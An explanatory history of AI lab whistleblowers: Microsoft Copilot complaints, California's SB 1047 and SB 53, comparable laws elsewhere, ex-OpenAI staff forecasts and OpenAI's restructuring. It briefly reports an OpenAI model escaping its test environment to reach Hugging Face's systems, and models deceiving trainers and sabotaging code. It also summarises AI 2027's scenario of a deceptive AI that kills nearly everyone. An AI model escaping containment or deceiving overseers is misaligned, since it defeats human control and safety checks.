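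On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. This time his evidence was much easier to check. He reported that the harmless prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman, and that other prompts produced pictures of violence and underage drinking. He had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool or at least give its app a mature age rating, and wanted the board to order an independent investigation, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. In his letter to the board, which Next (2024) published, he noted that Google had quickly suspended its own generator's images of people after similar complaints.

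Within two days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts CNBC reported, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff's *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024) tested them and confirmed the change. The image generator also began refusing to show children playing assassin with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. But it still produced images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

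GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* reported that Microsoft attributed the changes to "continuously monitoring" and adjusting its controls. Publicity probably played a part, because Jones had complained internally for three months before Microsoft blocked the same phrases that journalists had printed. The fix also took little effort. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT used the same image model but already had safeguards against many of these problems, so Microsoft knew that better filters were possible.

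Jones's claims were easier to check than Saunders's. Any reporter could type "car accident" into Microsoft's free generator and look at the result, but only OpenAI could check whether hundreds of its engineers had once been able to steal GPT-4. However, a public test also shows a company which phrases to block, and Microsoft could block them without meeting Jones's larger demands. Microsoft kept the generator on the market. The FTC confirmed receiving Jones's letter but declined to comment further.

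## 2024 to 2026: Insiders and the making of whistleblower law

By August 2024, two of the Right to Warn signatories, who had earlier asked companies for promises, were asking California for a law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic dangers and answer to the state's attorney general, and barred them from punishing staff who reported problems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which protects some AI staff who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken.

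### Insiders campaign for SB 1047

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Under the version the State Assembly considered in June 2024, a developer could not release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

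The Right to Warn letter reached legislators within two weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with three paragraphs quoted from the letter. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, so the letter did not inspire it, but it may have affected the whistleblower clause. In June the clause protected only employees who told the attorney general that a developer was not complying with the bill, and the committee noted that Wiener had agreed to keep working on it. By late August the clause covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The signatories had wanted this kind of protection, but the timing alone does not show that their letter led to the change.

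In August OpenAI publicly opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from the company, replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They wrote that staff would be the first to know if a lab did something seriously unsafe, so "Silencing them puts everyone at risk."

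They also answered OpenAI's argument that Washington should act instead, saying that no federal proposal protected whistleblowers and that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed its own. They thought the fear that developers would leave the state was contrived, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that it would do most of what the bill required. Those promises made it hard for OpenAI to argue that the safety work was unworkable. They did less to undercut its objection to a law, since a company can interpret a voluntary promise for itself and may reasonably fear having a court do so. Anthropic had asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial overall.

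On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and the head of legal at xAI. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one endorsed a particular law, and any current OpenAI employee who signed it publicly contradicted the company.

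The opponents had more political weight. They included Representative Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed and the US Chamber of Commerce. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. That objection concerned a "limited duty exemption" in an earlier draft. In June, the Assembly committee proposed deleting the exemption.

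### The veto and the second attempt

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

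Newsom did not mention whistleblowers, but his veto ended the bill's protections against retaliation, as Broad-Cavanagh pointed out in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*. Since Newsom had given no reason for opposing those protections, Wiener could bring them back without having to answer him.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report cited the Right to Warn letter and recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Scott Wiener's office later presented SB 53 as putting the group's recommendations into law. These documents link the letter to the statute, although Wiener had already put a whistleblower clause in SB 1047.

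Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, corporate officers and board members. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protections to employees in certain safety roles. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies had warned that insiders could reveal proprietary information. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to say who had been involved. There is strong evidence that companies influenced the bill, but not of which company asked for which wording.

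OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August to warn against a "patchwork of state rules" and urge him to align California with national standards. Anthropic supported the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two trade groups opposed it outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

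### What SB 53 protects

California already had a strong general whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code bars employers from punishing any employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. The Institute for Law & AI noted that a new law protecting only reports of violations would therefore have been largely redundant. AI staff lacked protection for reporting dangers that were legal.

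SB 53 helps them partly by making more things illegal. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The term covers companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. Any employee can report such a breach under Section 1102.5, whether or not she works on safety.

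The law also protects warnings about danger itself, but only from a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's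 control.

Under these protections, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the protections mostly apply only after someone has been hurt, but the statute does not support that reading. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that definition determines which incidents a company must report and which employees are covered, not which dangers those employees can report.

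Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee who has authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* cautions that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect disclosure to the press, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Someone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report. These requirements would have improved on the OpenAI policy described earlier, under which Compliance decided whether safety concerns reached the board. But the law does not forbid companies from trying to identify an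 anonymous reporter, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

### If the lab fires her

Suppose a covered employee reports a danger on Monday and her lab dismisses her on Friday for poor performance. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. The lab must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Two years of bad reviews might be enough, but a complaint her manager wrote on Wednesday, after she had reported the danger, probably would not.

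This partly answers Margaret Mitchell's complaint to the Senate that a company can fire someone at will and deny that it is retaliating. Once an employee has shown a link between her whistleblowing and how she was treated, the company can no longer win the case with a bare denial. The employee can also ask a judge for temporary relief before trial, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence. An order granting relief stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

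The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The prospect of a lawsuit is therefore a better deterrent than the fine.

### Who is left out

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. It does not protect outside firms that evaluate models either. It is unclear whether many employees are covered. For example, a security engineer who helps prevent the theft of models could count as managing the risk of a critical safety incident, but a court might limit coverage to specialists in catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI expects that the law covers most people whose work relates to safety.

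It was also hard to tell which companies the law applied to. The institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other labs may have crossed the computing threshold without publishing their computing figures.

Some serious harms fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising child-safety concerns about a planned product, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Either way, a warning about harm to children would not normally meet SB 53's test for danger, because it does not concern a weapon, an autonomous crime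 or a loss of control.

SB 53 also would not have outlawed the non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's old exit agreement. The law forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities, but not contracts that forbid public criticism.

### One skipped test under six laws

Suppose a lab promises in an internal launch plan to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, then skips the test to meet its release date. The lab has broken no law, because no law requires the test and the lab never published the promise or told anyone outside that it had run the test. A researcher reports the omission to a government office, and the lab fires her.

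| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can use it | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff in safety roles for dangers, all employees for violations | Yes, if she has a safety role and good reason to fear a catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act, with existing labour law | RAISE starts in January 2027, and the labour law is in force | Employees and contractors, under the labour law | Yes, if she reasonably sees a substantial and specific danger |
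| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts in January 2027 | Staff in safety roles | Not yet, and then on the same terms as California's danger clause |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted | Employees, plus contractors in the version attached to a defence bill | It would, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Only if skipping the test breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose |
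| US law for listed companies | In force, and covers Anthropic since November 2026 | Employees, including some who work for contractors | Only if she reasonably believes the lab misled investors |

In California the answer depends heavily on where the lab wrote down its promise. If a large developer's published framework included the test, skipping it would be a violation that every employee could report safely. The same would be true if the company had falsely announced that it had followed its framework. Because the promise was internal, she has to rely on the danger clause. A missing test shows only that the lab doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, not that it is. Her case would be much stronger if an earlier version of the model had already given useful advice about weapons.

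This gives labs a reason to keep their published frameworks vague. Staff can safely report a lab that breaks a specific promise, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to break.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own AI safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then had it largely rewritten on the model of SB 53, with a few stronger terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that legislators had removed the whistleblower clause in an earlier amendment. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections in the final amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026. But the San Francisco Public Press reported that the state would rely on its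 existing labour law, which fits MultiState's account better.

That loss matters less than it might seem, because New York's labour law already protects people in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths and covers contractors. It would protect the researcher better than California's AI-specific law, although she would usually have to try raising the problem with her employer before going to the authorities.

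Illinois copied California more closely. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* uses nearly the same words as SB 53 but adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It omits SB 53's special rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees, but keeps the state's general whistleblower law intact. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that companies' duty to follow a published framework begins only in 2028, a year after the whistleblower protections. An Illinois employee who sees her lab break its framework in 2027 will therefore not be able to report it as a breach of that duty.

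#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the issue of OpenAI's exit agreements in the summer of 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI staff who tell their company or the authorities about a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration, which OpenAI's exit agreement had required for disputes.

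In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections, which they considered weaker.

They gave an example of a gap in federal law. An OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment through a previously unknown weakness and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told the government. The existing federal standard of substantial and specific danger covers only government employees.

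#### Europe

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than any of the American laws, including contractors, shareholders, board members and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It requires the employer to justify any punishment that follows a report. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if officials fail to act on an earlier report in time.

However, the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, not about danger in general. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a biological weapons test might well be a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without formally breaking them, which would help the researcher if her lab had found a loophole. These protections help staff in London less than staff in Paris, since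 Britain has left the EU, and an employee in San Francisco would struggle to use them against an American employer.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Congress wrote the main whistleblower laws for listed companies after financial disasters. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial awards for whistleblowers, and double back pay for those who suffer retaliation after reporting to the SEC.

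Dodd-Frank already applied to private companies, as did the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers used in 2024. But since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, Dodd-Frank has protected only whistleblowers who report to the SEC. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its staff gained the wider protection of Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee can now tell her manager that the company is misleading investors and, if it punishes her for this, complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The company can't force her to take the complaint to arbitration. Staff at Google and Meta have had these rights for years.

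The change is smaller in California, because Section 1102.5 already protected internal reports of suspected violations of federal law. The listing matters more to employees in states with weaker laws and to anyone who wants to approach a member of Congress.

It also gives staff more statements to check. A listed company must regularly describe its business and risks to investors. If Anthropic told shareholders that it ran a certain test before every release and then skipped the test, an employee could reasonably suspect that the company had misled them. She would still need to explain why the test mattered to investors. In the hypothetical case, where the promise appeared only in an internal plan, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not help.

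Speaking out also becomes less financially risky once staff are free to sell their shares on the market, because they no longer depend on tender offers.

### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

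In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws. But by December, Transformer reported that none of the three leading bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

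A federal override of state law would harm whistleblowers most if it abolished companies' duties without replacing them. California's general protection for reporting violations would survive, but staff would have fewer violations to report. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Companies have less reason to want an override than they did in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard. The states avoided much of the patchwork OpenAI had warned about, largely by copying the law California had already narrowed.

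### Employers' objections

Companies worry that staff will use a safety complaint to expose trade secrets. Gandhi supported SB 53 but thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. The statute protects trade secrets mainly by limiting who receives the information. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. The statute also excludes contractors, but this adds little protection because their reports would go to the same officials. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees.

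The security objection is harder to answer. A report might describe how to get dangerous advice out of a model, or how to steal the model itself. Officials would then hold information that criminals and foreign governments want. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours stronger protections, points out that SB 53 doesn't require the outside channels to keep reports confidential, and that the attorney general's office needs access to specialist expertise. Both problems are reasons to build a secure office with technical staff, as some researchers have proposed, rather than to protect fewer people.

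Employers also object to vague standards, because a manager needs to know which complaints the law protects before disciplining anyone. Sayidali and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific danger" has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades, and that courts have not taken it to mean a catastrophe. SB 53's narrower wording may have made this problem worse. An employee now has to judge whether her job makes her a covered employee and whether a danger might injure 51 people or 49. If she guesses wrong, she may have no protection under the law's danger clause, even if the danger was real.

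### Little record of use so far

Nobody outside the government can yet say how many people have used SB 53. Staff disclosures are confidential, and the attorney general does not have to start publishing annual reports on them until January 2027, a year after the law took effect. Those reports will contain only anonymised totals. Retaliation lawsuits would be more visible, but no widely reported ruling has settled who counts as a covered employee.

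Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with requiring companies to tell employees about their rights, which should at least help with the ignorance of reporting systems that AIWI found among lab staff. The first totals will still be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that labs are keeping to their frameworks or that their employees do not trust the hotline.

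## 2024 to 2025: Former insiders as forecasters, litigants and advocates

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to a manager or a public authority, but several people who left OpenAI in 2024 wanted a wider audience. They no longer had an employer who could discipline them. Two of them wrote forecasts that reached policymakers in Washington. Twelve former employees intervened in a court case over who would control OpenAI, and others became independent critics of the labs.

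### Why OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. In April 2024 the company fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information.

In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Human resources gave him a formal warning after he raised these concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI, and that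 the company had told him the security memo was "a major reason for my being fired", NDTV reported.

OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his other claims, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

Both sides accept that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board. Outsiders cannot settle either question without seeing the memo, the warning and the document. If SB 53's danger clause had existed at the time, it might have protected the memo, but not the document he sent to outside researchers.

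### *Situational Awareness*

Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays. He estimated that the computing power used in training was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing an equal gain. Together these make roughly a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. GPT-4 had seemed to him about as capable as a bright high-school student, so he considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

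He then argued that companies would run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system to do AI research, making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military advantage of a one- to three-year lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won a ground war in 100 hours. He thought China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing the algorithms from the poorly guarded labs.

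He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful", arguing that if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would have a strong reason to cheat and to fear that the other was cheating. He advised locking down the labs, building the largest data centres in the United States and using AI for American defence. He predicted that the government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that with a lead of about two years, America could spend six months on safety at a critical moment without losing its lead. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

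Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around, and that Aschenbrenner spoke privately with some policymakers, but does not name them. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted something very similar, but the idea was circulating widely by then, so the similarity doesn't prove that the commission got it from him.

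### *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked losing his OpenAI equity to keep his freedom to criticise the company, wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future, with the blogger Scott Alexander and three other forecasters. *AI 2027* lists his experience at OpenAI among its sources, alongside trend data, war games and comments from experts (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

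The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over its programming early in 2027 and then most of its research. Chinese spies steal one of the models. The company's researchers later find evidence that its newest system is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because it fears losing its lead over China, and within a few years the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts the system down and builds a more transparent one, and humanity survives, although a handful of people end up with enormous power.

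Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They have since become much more explicit about policy. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", he told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* also complains that readers generally took the scenario as a warning about competition with China. Vance's answer fits that reading, though he could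 have held the view before he read the scenario.

### Why they disagreed

The two former colleagues both expected AI to automate AI research within a few years, thought the labs could not keep their secrets from China, and considered controlling superhuman AI an unsolved problem.

They disagreed about how hard that problem was. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve it with some extra months, so he wanted the United States to have a lead large enough to allow for them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues believe companies are not on track to solve it. If they are right, a two-year lead is useful only if someone is willing to give it up, which nobody is willing to do in the darker ending of *AI 2027*.

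They also disagreed about when to negotiate. Aschenbrenner wanted to win first and then negotiate from strength, while Kokotajlo's group wants an agreement before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher. Working at OpenAI could teach them how fast models were improving, but it gave them no special insight into whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

### How the forecasts have fared

By late 2026 both works look much better as technology forecasts than many critics expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's scorecard, found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. He had expected models to improve by spending longer on each problem, and within months OpenAI released o1, which worked that way. He had also predicted that electricity would limit data centre construction. When the best model scored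 60% on a difficult science test, he predicted that the next generation or two of models would master it, and one scored 94% in 2026.

His political predictions were less accurate. The labs have not merged into a national project, Congress has not spent trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies has formed to build AGI. Washington loosened its controls on chip exports and approved large sales to the Gulf, where he had warned against building data centres. According to the scorecard, his optimism about controlling AI also looks much less justified now that researchers have caught models deceiving their trainers and sabotaging code. Some of his deadlines have not passed.

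The best evidence on *AI 2027* comes from its authors, who published their forecasting errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

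They then moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, that outcome had a chance of under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a lab's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

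The two sets of results measure different things. The 65% figure averages benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other indicators for 2025. The later estimate concerns one company's research in late 2026, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the insiders were closer than most professional forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

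### What OpenAI had promised its recruits

Former staff also had evidence about the past. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its investors' interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the new corporation but no longer control it.

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They told the court that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control to recruit, assuring candidates and staff that it would put safety and the public ahead of profit. According to the brief, Altman told an all-staff meeting in 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount". Staff had also relied on the company's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping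 any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, wrote in a separate declaration that the company had used its mission to attract idealistic people without letting it restrain growth.

OpenAI answered that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". This did not address the objection, because under the December plan the nonprofit would survive as a wealthy charity without the power to overrule the business.

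Later that month, about ten former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton and other outsiders in signing *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to go to court to block OpenAI's plan and to keep the nonprofit in control. They chose these two officials because the law already gave them power over charities' assets. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so either could have sued.

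On 5 May OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general negotiated for nearly six more months, and in October they agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the restructuring.

| What the former staff wanted to keep | Final terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and owns about 26% of the shares |
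| Duty to the mission above profit | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but can weigh investors' interests on other questions |
| Limits on investors' profits | None |
| An independent board | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, and its chair cannot be a director of the company |

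This was a partial victory. The nonprofit can still overrule the chief executive, the power at issue in November 2023, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise.

OpenAI said it made the May decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Both attorneys general were already examining the plan when the former staff wrote to them, and dozens of California charities, Musk and Meta had campaigned against it. The former staff added first-hand testimony about what OpenAI had told its own people, which none of the other critics could give.

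### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He was friendly about OpenAI and said he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased.

In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that develops standards for outside audits of frontier labs but does not conduct the audits itself. Its proposed scale of audits runs from limited outside testing, roughly what happens now, to inspections rigorous enough to support a treaty between rival governments. The top level is relevant to Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, because governments are much less tempted to cheat when inspectors are likely to notice.

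Adler worked at OpenAI on tests for dangerous AI abilities and left in late 2024. He announced his departure in January 2025, saying he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and began publishing his own investigations. In one, he obtained the full record of a Canadian man's three-week conversation with ChatGPT, during which the man came to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler analyzed 200 of the chatbot's messages using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and made public. They flagged more than 85% of the messages for unwavering agreement with the user.

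He needed to know that the classifiers existed and what a company could do with them, but he didn't need any confidential information. Anyone with the same transcript could repeat his work. The analysis showed that OpenAI had a way to detect such conversations, but not whether it was using one.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 and had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also demanded that Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, provide records of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional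 offices. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Musk was suing the company and that several organisations had opposed the restructuring soon afterwards. He thought it reasonable to ask who was funding them and whether they were working with Musk. Encode and The Midas Project denied any link to Musk.

The question about funding was legitimate in a lawsuit against Musk, a rival who had donated millions to one of the groups OpenAI questioned, the Future of Life Institute, years earlier. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill. The demand was a warning to former employees that a company could use litigation to learn of their private conversations with campaigners, even if it could no longer hold them to a non-disparagement clause.

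Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly the day Calvin told his story. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he wrote, the tactics did not seem great, and OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". OpenAI did not publicly withdraw the subpoenas in response. Achiam disclosed nothing confidential, and colleagues could not easily dismiss him as a habitual dissenter because he had criticised the Right to Warn letter in 2024 for encouraging leaks. He was still at OpenAI the following February, when it dissolved his team and gave him a new role.

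### Did the writing speed up the race?

Many safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into an argument for going faster. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his story of national rivalry makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner and admired his essays, told Goldman that people who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use them even if Aschenbrenner did not share that view.

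There is little evidence that he had a large effect. He himself reported that American labs were already planning much bigger data centres when he wrote. He wanted officials to tighten security and keep advanced chips away from China, but they loosened export controls. They did adopt some of his language. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points to a November 2025 executive order that compared a federal AI science programme to the Manhattan Project. He may therefore have made racing easier to justify while having little success in securing the precautions he wanted alongside it.

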